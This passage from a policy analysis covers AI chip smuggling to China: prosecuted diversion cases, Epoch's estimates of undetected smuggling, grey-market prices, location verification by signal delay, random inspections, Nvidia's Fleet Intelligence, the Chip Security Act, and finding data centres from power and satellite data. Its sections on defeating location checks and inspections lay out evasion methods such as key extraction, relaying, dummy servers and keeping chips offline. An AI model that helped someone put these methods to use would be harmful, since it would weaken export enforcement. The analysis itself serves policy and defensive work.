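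The case closest in size to an attacker's purchase comes from Texas. Alan Hao Hsu's company, Hao Global, had been inactive for ten years when it began buying H100s and H200s in October 2024. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that the company operated from a vacant office suite and bought, or tried to buy, $160.8 million worth of chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Its shipping papers described the first shipment as "Computer Servers". Hsu sent it to Singapore in November 2024 and then to Hong Kong.

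Hao Global was also a shell with almost no assets, yet more than $50 million in wire transfers came from companies and people with ties to China, a federal prosecutor says in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). A seller that compared the company's bank transfers with its history could have become suspicious at the first order. Commerce agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025, four months after the buying began, and Hsu was arrested in May. He and his company pleaded guilty, so these facts rest on an admission. About $50 million worth of chips had already reached China. Epoch, citing the plea deal, counts these as 1,776 H100s.

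In a related case, an undercover agent watched workers in a New Jersey warehouse replace Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand. Federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. Few other investigations were this quick, and this one depended on having an agent inside the warehouse.

In an even more obvious mismatch, prosecutors in Florida allege that a company called Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal, acted as the buyer for GPUs bound for China. According to Epoch, the case involved 400 A100s, an older and weaker chip.

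In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over 130 B300 servers, 74 of which allegedly entered China. Those 74 servers would hold 592 chips, more than twice as many as it takes to exceed the US limit of 12 million TPP. Investigators can therefore find a fleet of the size a serious attacker might want. In this case, though, the offence they were investigating was moving the servers to China.

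Journalists have also found diverted servers in China. After the press reported that Nvidia-based servers made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte were in Shanghai, Gigabyte compared serial numbers and found that it had shipped them to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Astera's *Gigabyte выяснила происхождение обнаруженных в Китае серверов Nvidia* reports that Gigabyte still did not know how they had reached China.

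### Estimating what nobody caught

These cases include only the diversion that someone noticed. To estimate the rest, Epoch built two models, one of chips leaving legitimate suppliers and one of chips on sale in China. Since smugglers have to obtain every chip before they can resell it, the two estimates should be similar. Epoch ran both models as Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw a random value for each uncertain input and record the spread of results.

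The diversion model starts from a list of cases in 2024 and 2025. The list adds up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, of which Supermicro and Megaspeed supply 89 percent. If Megaspeed turned out to have all its chips, the total would fall to about 171,000 H100e. Epoch reduces the total to allow for false and exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then divides by the share of all diversion that it thinks has come to light:

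total diverted = alleged amount × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate

Epoch's median detection rate is about 25 percent and its median result is 530,000 H100e. Multiplying the two implies that the model accepts roughly 130,000 H100e of the alleged amount as real, less than half. Keeping that number fixed and changing only the detection rate shows how much depends on it:

| Detection rate | Total diverted (H100e) |
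|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 170,000 |

These results span most of Epoch's 90 percent interval for diversion, 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the uncertainty comes from one number that nobody has measured. Epoch gives that number's 90 percent range as 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note. The inconsistency matters only for the low end of the estimate.

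Epoch chose the median partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25 and 33 percent. It set the rate higher than for some other illicit flows because catching a repeat offender exposes their earlier deals. That reasoning is plausible for Supermicro, where one indictment covered two years of orders. But the comparison with tax evasion and fraud is loose, because tax authorities already know who most taxpayers are, while a smuggler can set up a new company for each purchase.

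The resale model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling from 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or about 120,000 chips in total. Epoch also assumes that these sellers handle about 82 percent of smuggled chips and that end users import the rest themselves, which raises the total to around 145,000. Epoch's final figure for 2024, which also draws on the diversion model, is 169,000.

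The resale model's median estimate for both years together is 700,000 H100e. Epoch combines this with the diversion result, which it weights more heavily because prosecutors' documents contain specific quantities. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined interval is narrower, relative to its median, than either model's own because averaging two uncertain estimates cancels some of their errors. The narrower interval is justified only if those errors are unrelated. They are probably somewhat related, since both models rely on press investigations and five cases appear in both sets of evidence. If reporters overestimated smuggling, both models would be too high, so the lower bound of 290,000 is less certain than it looks.

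Two earlier estimates are in the same range. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90 percent interval from 20,000 to 800,000. In April 2025 Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended their figure to the end of 2025. The table gives the medians from Epoch's comparison.

| Estimate | 2024 (H100e) | 2025 (H100e) | Both years (H100e) | Both years (chips) |
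|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | from CNAS | 312,000 | 452,000 | 378,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 466,000 |

Epoch's total is about 25% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but almost 50% higher in H100e. The second gap is larger because Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were newer B200s and B300s. The indictment and the Financial Times both support the assumption that a large share were newer chips.

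The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch based the resale part of its model on the CNAS method. A mistake in the assumed number of chips per vendor would therefore affect all three. Their shared conclusion that smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips is still well supported, because the court cases alone suggest well over 100,000 H100e and investigators are unlikely to have found nearly all the smuggled chips.

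### What the grey market reveals

Selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, so vendors there can advertise them fairly openly. This lets journalists see smuggling that export officials cannot. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online and contacted 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11 of them.

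The number of shops is a poor measure of sales volume. One supplier could trade under several names, or several brokers could offer the same batch of chips. A shop could also advertise chips it doesn't have and try to find them only after a customer pays. The top of Epoch's range for sales per vendor is almost 60 times the bottom, which reflects how little anyone knows about the sellers and stock behind each advertisement.

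Order sizes are more useful. Many of the sellers in the Journal's report handled dozens of chips a month. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. An order of 200 or 300 would be enough for a campaign like GTG-1002's on most of the chips and models compared earlier, and the order of 2,000 would exceed the fleet of 750. So a functioning grey market could supply a serious attacker with chips the manufacturers had already lost track of, and no seller outside China would handle the attacker's order.

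Resale prices reflect how hard the chips are to get. Epoch estimates that they are 1.5 to 2 times what manufacturers charge. One broker sold chips for $103 million that would have cost about $50 million from the manufacturer, and another sold $180 million worth for $230 million. At a mark-up of 50 to 100 percent, 750 H100s would cost $28 million to $38 million instead of $19 million. An intelligence service could easily afford that, but it would be a serious expense for most criminal groups.

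A lower mark-up on smuggled chips could mean that supply had risen or that demand had fallen, so anyone using prices to judge whether enforcement works would have to separate the two. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for legal sale in China. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion worth of smuggled chips reached China in the following three months. When the United States lifted the restriction in July, demand on the grey market seemed to fall.

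A foreign intelligence service could watch these markets for unusual buyers, since a vendor who sells 200 chips to a stranger may remember the sale. But this works only where there is an open grey market. In a country that can legally import accelerators, there would be no grey market to watch, because an attacker would buy from an ordinary distributor.

### Whether smuggled chips are practical

Nvidia says that building data centres from smuggled chips is impractical. It would probably be difficult, because a large installation needs spare parts, software updates and matching network equipment, and Nvidia can refuse to help a customer who should not have the chips. A buyer that asks for help also risks discovery. Epoch cites a $120 million order that a broker placed for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff to make sure the equipment was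 properly installed.

Buyers' behaviour suggests that these problems are manageable. Customers in China have paid up to twice the normal price, and prosecutors say the orders through Company-1 continued for two years. Buyers would be unlikely to spend billions of dollars on machines they could not run. Supermicro's servers were also complete systems, so recipients did not have to assemble a data centre from loose chips. A House committee also concluded that DeepSeek had built its model with restricted Nvidia hardware. If so, smuggled or otherwise forbidden chips have been used for training, which is harder than inference.

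The purchases do not show how well the machines ran. Breakdowns may have greatly reduced their computing power. Nvidia may be right that a smuggled data centre is a poor investment compared with a legal one, but that comparison does not apply to an attacker with no legal option.

Nvidia's argument is weakest for inference. One failed server can interrupt work on many others in a training cluster, but servers that each run their own copy of a finished model can fail without affecting the rest. If an attacker with 94 servers lost a tenth of them in a year and could not repair any, 85 would still be working. The attacker would also need little from Nvidia after installation, since anyone can download the software for running open models. Refusing support would raise the attacker's costs slightly but not make the servers useless.

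### What a single purchase leaves behind

The large schemes left evidence mainly because they lasted so long. Suppose each transaction had a 5 percent chance of alerting someone, independently of the others. A scheme with 41 transactions, like the one in Singapore, would have an 88 percent chance of discovery. An attacker who bought 750 chips in four orders would have a 19 percent chance, and one who bought them in a single order would have a 5 percent chance. The 5 percent figure is invented, and a single order for 750 chips would attract more attention than one for 180, but repeated transactions still raise the chance of discovery.

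A long-running scheme also needs many people. Sun's plan for the August 2025 audit called for about 100 workers, with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus, and any of the workers could have revealed the scheme. Someone who keeps 94 servers at their declared address doesn't need to stage anything like this for an audit.

We can infer little about this buyer from Epoch's detection rate. The rate is a share of all smuggled computing power, and two very large cases dominate it. Investigators could have found a quarter of the total volume while missing almost every small scheme. The many small vendors in China suggest this, although some of them may have been selling chips from the large schemes. The resale model would also miss an attacker who kept the chips, because none would appear on the market. The statistics would also exclude a lawful purchase, however well officials enforced export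 law.

A one-off buyer lacks the trust that Company-1 had built up as a major customer. A new firm with no history, an empty office and money from unexplained sources should look suspicious on its first order. Hao Global had all of these features, yet its first sale went through. That sale was worth $10.8 million, which would have bought about 380 chips at the average price of those that reached China. Two sales of that size would have supplied a fleet of 750. The chips left for Singapore three months before agents stopped the shipment in Atlanta.

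## Checking where chips are after they are sold

Checks on buyers don't help once chips have left the seller, so researchers and lawmakers want ways to locate chips after they are sold. An authority can time a chip's reply to a signal to estimate how far away it is, or send someone to inspect the site.

### How a reply's delay limits the distance

Satellite positioning seems the obvious tool, but GPS signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and are open to faking, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains. The leading alternative, delay-based location verification, measures how long a chip takes to answer a message over the internet. It relies on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations. Each check has four steps:

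1. A landmark server sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key that it holds, and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip. An old reply would contain the wrong number.
4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

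Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 1 ms must be within about 100 km of the sender. It is usually much closer, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

Suppose a buyer declares a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 km from Shenzhen. A signal from a landmark in Kuala Lumpur would need at least 25 ms to reach Shenzhen and return. If a signed reply arrives within 5 ms, the chip is within 500 km of the landmark, which rules out China but not Singapore or parts of Indonesia and Thailand.

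An owner can add delay to a chip's reply but can't remove it, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near, while a slow one proves very little. A 40 ms reply could come from a chip in Shenzhen, a chip on a congested connection in Kuala Lumpur, or a chip whose owner slowed the reply on purpose. A slow reply to a landmark in Hong Kong therefore doesn't show that a chip is outside China, so the owner has to prove that the chip is somewhere it is allowed to be. AI Frontiers points out that deliberate slowing would widen the area of possible locations, perhaps to the whole globe, and that this would look suspicious.

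The figure of 200 km per millisecond is for signals in fibre. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a regulator worried about a state with its own fast radio links should allow 150 km for each millisecond of the round trip.

Several landmarks locate a chip more precisely than one, because the chip must be where all their circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes software that estimates the chip's most likely position from the delays. Indirect routes and congestion make these estimates less accurate, though internet providers could help by supplying maps of their networks. An owner can distort the estimate by adding delay, but the chip still can't be farther away than the maximum distance.

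The system would be cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, that it would need 100 to 500 landmarks, each costing about $25,000 a year. The upper end, $12.5 million a year, is about the price of 500 H100s. IAPS estimates that updating the chips' firmware, their built-in software, would cost under $1 million.

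### What the tests have measured

Transformer reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calls this prototype "rudimentary". The demonstration is good evidence that an H100 can sign replies to a landmark, but it doesn't show how closely a landmark could locate the chip, because neither account gives the prototype's accuracy.

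Accuracy figures exist for two other Nvidia chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) used 167 landmarks to place a V100, an older data-centre chip, within 270 km of its declared site, and rejected all 11 decoys. It also located a B200 to within 44 km. The method identifies chips by physical differences instead of secret keys, and it assumes the machine's operator cooperates.

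Either result would be enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China. Telling neighbouring countries apart is harder, because a circle of 44 km around a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, includes Singapore. None of these distances is small enough to identify which building to search.

### How an owner could defeat the check

A signature is reliable only while the key stays secret. James Petrie, a chip-security specialist, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the silicon and difficult to remove. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) notes, however, that Nvidia didn't design the security system around the key to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access, and suggests that a well-equipped laboratory might extract the key. The owner could then leave a decoy holding the key at the declared address and move the real chip. A state might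 manage this, but every chip has its own key, so it would have to repeat the work 750 times to hide 750 chips.

An owner might also reinstall older firmware that lacks the location check. Scher and Thiergart think the H100's protection against this is probably too weak, and that a secure system could need new chips.

A machine at the declared address could also relay the challenge to a chip somewhere else. If the landmark times the real chip's signed reply, relaying can't help much, because the longer journey adds time. Relaying does work against a check that times one machine and identifies another. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that private high-speed lines could make a distant chip seem closer, presumably if the regulator based its time limit on slower public routes. An adversary who took over a landmark could invent the measurements.

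Tee and Happel want to replace the keys with fingerprints, which come from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. Their program makes different parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they update it varies from chip to chip. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its results for many random starting numbers. A landmark would later send the chip one of those numbers and compare the result with the record.

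In a test on 24 rented H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and the better match of two runs identified it every time. If the single-run error rate held for 100,000 chips, each round of single-run checks would produce about 1,200 false alarms. Nobody yet knows whether the fingerprints stay the same as chips age, heat up or travel.

A bigger problem is that an owner could hide a chip's move by making the program run faster. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a speedup of just 1 percent would save 29 ms, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge this danger and say that people should repeatedly try to break the method before anyone relies on it.

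The simplest way to defeat any of these checks is to leave the chip offline. Chips in crates can't respond to a landmark, so Avellar and Grunewald expect the method to miss diversion during shipping and storage. An attacker could also run a model on an isolated network and use a separate computer to connect to the internet. Since only text has to pass between the two, isolation would be less of a burden for this attacker than for a cloud company with thousands of customers.

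Chips sold before the system existed raise the same difficulty. Their owners would have to install the new firmware, and those with something to hide won't do so voluntarily. The method does little to locate the 22 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025, except where an authority or supplier can make owners enrol.

### What a missed check-in means

When a chip doesn't respond, the authority can no longer confirm the chip's location. The chip may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off, behind a new firewall or in storage until a building opens.

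Ordinary failures can far outnumber thefts among the chips that miss a check. In a hypothetical example, smugglers have taken 100 of 10,000 chips, none of those 100 responds, and 5 percent of the rest miss any given monthly check. That month, 595 chips would fail to respond, of which only 17 percent were stolen. If the ordinary failures were random and short, about 125 chips would miss two months in a row, and 80 percent of those would be stolen. Real failures tend to last longer and come in groups, since one power cut can disconnect a whole site, so a second missed check would be weaker evidence of theft than in this example.

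A pattern of missed check-ins is more informative than a single one. If none of the chips in an order check in after delivery, or if 94 servers stop checking in on the same afternoon and don't resume, an investigator has a good reason to visit. The investigator can't tell from the missed check-ins where the chips are now, but can find their last owner and last confirmed address in the records.

A list of owners whose chips don't respond to location checks could help detect an attacker who isn't smuggling anything. A small company that bought 750 chips and never connected them would appear on the list, whatever its nationality. Banks and defence contractors with isolated networks would appear too. An attacker whose chips respond from their declared address would still pass every check.

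### Inspecting a random sample

When a missed signal leaves a chip's location uncertain, an on-site inspection can settle it. In Avellar and Grunewald's proposed procedure, the owner first supplies the export licence, a list of serial numbers and a map of the racks. Inspectors then pick chips at random, find them, compare their serial numbers with the records and look for signs of tampering. For stronger proof, they can switch a chip on and have it sign a cryptographic challenge.

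Inspectors don't need to check every chip. If a share *f* of the chips is missing and inspectors make *n* random checks, then:

chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of the chips are missing, each check has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 300 checks all find nothing is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site, as long as inspectors sample only a small part of the chips.

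| Situation | Share missing | Random checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed's reported gap | 37% | 7 |
| 750 chips gone from an owner of 10,000 | 7.5% | 39 |
| One chip in a hundred gone | 1% | 299 |
| 750 chips gone from an owner of 2 million | 0.04% | about 8,000 |

Sampling therefore works very well for detecting a company that has shipped much of its chip stock abroad, but poorly for detecting a small fleet missing from a giant cloud company.

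The formula assumes that the checks are independent, but thieves usually take whole servers. If 1 percent of servers are missing and inspectors check all eight chips in each of 38 servers, those 304 chips amount to only 38 independent checks, and the chance of finding a missing server is about 32 percent instead of 95 percent. Inspectors should check one chip in each of 300 servers to keep the chance at about 95 percent.

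Even an honest owner will be missing some chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. If an owner's records were a year out of date, a sample of 300 chips would have a 74 percent chance of including at least one that had been replaced. An inspector who finds one missing chip should ask for the repair record before suspecting a crime.

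### When the owner controls what inspectors see

Sampling fails if the owner chooses which chips are inspected. An owner with 9,900 chips in place and 100 in China will show the inspectors only chips that are in place, so the inspectors have no chance of detecting the missing 100, whether they check 30 chips or 3,000.

False units have the same effect. If inspectors recognise a false unit only some of the time, the formula becomes:

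chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f × q)^n

Here *q* is the chance of recognising a false unit. If the owner has replaced 1 percent of the chips and inspectors recognise one fake in ten, 300 checks give a 26 percent chance of detection, compared with 95 percent if they recognise every fake. If they recognise none, more checks don't help. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case were meant to exploit this weakness. Requiring each sampled chip to sign a challenge would have exposed them, because an empty server can't sign.

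Advance notice helps a dishonest owner too, because it leaves time to bring chips back or build replicas. Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests as an alternative. BIS would name a chip by serial number, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy or trade office. BIS could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime. Inspectors would choose the chip and wouldn't have to travel, though embassy staff would need training to spot a copied serial number.

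Video inspections are cheaper still, but an owner could substitute AI-generated footage. Inspectors can make this harder by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code they have just received. Avellar and Grunewald rate video below a physical visit and would use it to follow up on doubts.

Inspections also cover only the places that inspectors know about. Avellar and Grunewald note that international nuclear inspectors, who concentrated on declared facilities, failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. Chip inspectors could similarly miss an attacker whose chips are not on any list.

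### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia sells much of the world's AI computing power, and it now has software that could report where its chips are. It announced the monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. According to NVIDIA (2026), the customer installs a small open-source program on each server. The program sends data on the chips' temperature, power use and health to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer can see an inventory of every site.

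The service can also check that a chip is running approved firmware, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the cryptographic proof of identity works on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. The service also monitors H100s and H200s, but without that proof, so an owner could more easily report false data about them.

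Fleet Intelligence was voluntary at first. Jacobs argued in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it. Nvidia also could not switch off a chip that turned up in the wrong country.

In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they want to become official partners, a status that brings better access to scarce chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. At that point Nvidia still did not automatically receive location data from every user. On 30 November it announced that all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*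 adds that Nvidia will physically inspect customers' sites after delivery, but that Nvidia has not said what happens to a company that refuses.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, which is under 2 percent of the roughly seven million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Epoch estimates Nvidia had sold by late 2025. The new requirement will raise that share, but it is aimed at neoclouds, companies that rent out chips. Neither the announcement nor the partner scheme requires a buyer who wants 94 servers for its own use to install anything.

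Outsiders also have to trust Nvidia's account of what it finds. In November its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, which is hard to reconcile with the reported gap of 50,000. A published count by an independent inspector would be better evidence.

### The Chip Security Act

Bills in Congress would make some form of checking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching House bill days later. The original version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July revision, extended the deadline to a year.

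On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. The vote came a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges. Some summaries, including one in Asianet Newsable, said the bill would mandate location verification. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that it does not force companies to adopt location tracking or remote shutdown.

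The bill's wording supports ZDNet Korea's account. In June the bill's House sponsor offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted an exported chip. The mechanism could be a delay-based check, a periodic on-site audit, or a regular statement from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

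| Time after enactment | What the June text provides |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Commerce publishes draft rules |
| 1 year | Commerce issues final rules and requires a mechanism for exported chips |
| 2 years | Commerce assesses whether chips need stronger mechanisms |
| Up to about 4 years | Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms |

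The text doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches, limits on where a chip can operate, or physical changes to hardware for location checks. It exempts chips inside the United States. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they overburdened US competitiveness and foreign chips outside the rules had become common.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a self-described non-expert, objects that the bill's "periodic" audits need not be random. This objection is sound, because an owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. Rehman also criticizes the long deadlines. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic checks might not apply until December 2027, and stronger ones might not apply until about the end of 2030.

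The June text also softened the duty to report problems. In the March version that Rehman quotes, the final rule "includes" a requirement to tell BIS when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is in an allowed place, but in the June version the rule only "may include" one. Without that duty, a company could notice that 94 servers had stopped responding and not report it.

The bill's most useful provision for finding attackers would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of every exported AI chip, with its location and current user. This registry of chips outside the United States would include buyers with no connection to China. The rest of the bill is about whether chips have reached "destinations of concern", so it wouldn't apply to an attacker's servers in Romania.

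By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Eastland reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent it needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the defence bill with minimal changes. Both houses still had to pass the defence bill, which they have done every year for half a century.

Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The chip's system would have to verify the licence before it could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In 2025 he told Reuters that unlicensed chips should not be able to start up at all. A licence requirement would come much closer to controlling unlicensed inference, because the chips would not work for a buyer without a licence.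 It would also allow someone to disable a customer's hardware, which the current bill avoids.

### The industry's objections

Chip companies first argued that the technology wasn't ready. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and the trade group TechNet asked Congress for a full review of the technology's feasibility before any law was passed. In March 2026 the association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

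The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, replies that working prototypes exist and that Nvidia itself has called software-based checks "technically feasible to develop". It also considers it a trap to demand that companies first prove the system at global scale, because the companies oppose the deployment that would provide the proof. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds is stronger evidence, because a company wouldn't impose software it thought couldn't work.

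That shows the checks can work when the owner cooperates. We still don't know whether they can resist a hostile owner, so the industry is right to call them "untested" in that respect. Supporters answer that even an imperfect check raises the cost of smuggling and helps BIS decide where to send its few inspectors.

Companies also worry about losing foreign customers, who may turn to Huawei if they see American chips as surveillance devices. Chinese officials have questioned whether Nvidia's chips contain hidden controls, and critics compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US plan to give the government access to encrypted communications. Supporters point out that a delay-based check reveals only a rough location and none of the customer's data. Nvidia's own product, Fleet Intelligence, collects much more, including how heavily each chip is used, so that reassurance doesn't necessarily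 apply to it.

AI Frontiers suggests that reliable location checks could also make Washington more willing to approve chip exports to countries where it now fears smuggling. Huizenga's text calls for Commerce to consider easing export approvals in return for such checks.

The last dispute is over the deadline. Opponents said 180 days was unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. IAPS thought a firmware update could be ready in as little as six months. Congress compromised by allowing a year and not requiring new hardware for location checks. Firmware can locate the chips of owners who cooperate. But if Scher and Thiergart are right that secure checks could need new chips, not requiring new hardware leaves the system weakest against a state willing to take its chips apart.

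## Finding sites by electricity, heat and satellite images

A chip that doesn't respond to location checks still uses electricity while it runs, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Thousands of chips in one place also need a large building, a substation and rows of cooling units. Utilities, planning offices and satellites record these signs, so an authority can look for the site even when it has lost track of the chips.

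### What each method measures

Electricity companies know from the connection request how much power a site's owner expects to need at most, and from the meter how much the site actually uses. These two figures can differ widely. Malaysia's government wants to stop data centres from reserving capacity one to three years before they need it, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026).

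Neither number includes power that a site generates for itself. In the United States, permits fill part of this gap, because a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators or gas turbines. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the organisation tracks large data centres, permits are among the most reliable sources on a site's future plans. But many local governments, especially outside the United States, don't publish permits.

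Satellite photographs show the cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building. From its type and size, analysts can estimate how much heat the site can remove. The estimate doesn't show how much hardware is installed, because a half-empty hall has the same fans as a full one.

Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a site is operating. Thermal imaging from satellites is less developed. The company SatVu launched a thermal satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026, and each pixel in its images covers up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says warm roofs, chillers and substations would probably be visible at that resolution, but leaves testing this to later research.

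Photographs taken over months also show construction: cleared land, then foundations, steel frames, roofs and finally cooling equipment. Most data-centre projects take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, so an analyst watching the right piece of land could learn about a large site long before it starts operating.

### What satellites showed at two known sites

The Federation of American Scientists, a US research group with long experience of nuclear sites, compared satellite images of two data centres with what their owners and the local utility had said.

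On 15 October 2024 the company Khazna announced that construction had begun on a 100 MW data centre with 20 halls in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A free satellite image from the day before shows the outline of the site. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it had also moved the data centre's expected completion date from late 2025 to December 2026.

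The other site was Colossus, the data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where the AI company xAI had about 200,000 chips. The analyst found three substations. The local utility had said that one would supply 8 MW and another 150 MW. The third was about the same size as the 150 MW one, so the analyst inferred that it would supply about as much. This estimate matched the utility's later plans, but it depended on the utility having published a figure for the neighbouring substation.

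Aerial photographs showed that xAI had 35 gas turbines at Colossus in April 2025, when it had been offered permits for 15. Someone had hired an aeroplane to photograph the site because people in Memphis already knew where it was and suspected a problem. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and an image from October 2025 shows 12.

Both examples are good evidence that satellites can check claims about a known site, but much weaker evidence that they can find an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists says that even a very large data centre may look too generic for an analyst to identify without knowing its location. Searching is also expensive. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so a single pass over Malaysia, at about 330,000 square kilometres, would cost at least about $5 million. An intelligence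 agency with its own satellites could avoid that cost but would still have to recognise the building.

### From fans to chips

Epoch tracks data centres in a public database, the Frontier Data Centers Hub. It usually learns of a site from news reports, company announcements or social media before turning to satellite images. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, for example, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of Madison County, where they found freshly cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Occasionally they find a site by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres while looking for a Meta one in Ohio.

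Once they have found the cooling equipment, they estimate the site's power from it. They call the power that goes to computing equipment "IT power", and calculate it like this:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is needed because the equipment also removes heat from lights and power supplies. To get the power of the whole site, they multiply IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, unless they have better information. To get the number of chips, they use:

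chips = IT power ÷ (power of each chip × server and network overhead)

At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated their capacity at 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. Other results are less precise. For Colossus, the method gives a range of 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published 300 MW.

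Epoch AI says that the true capacity could in theory be half or twice the model's estimate. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of it. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch had used the same data to tune it. In its notes, Epoch estimates more cautiously that the IT power figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time.

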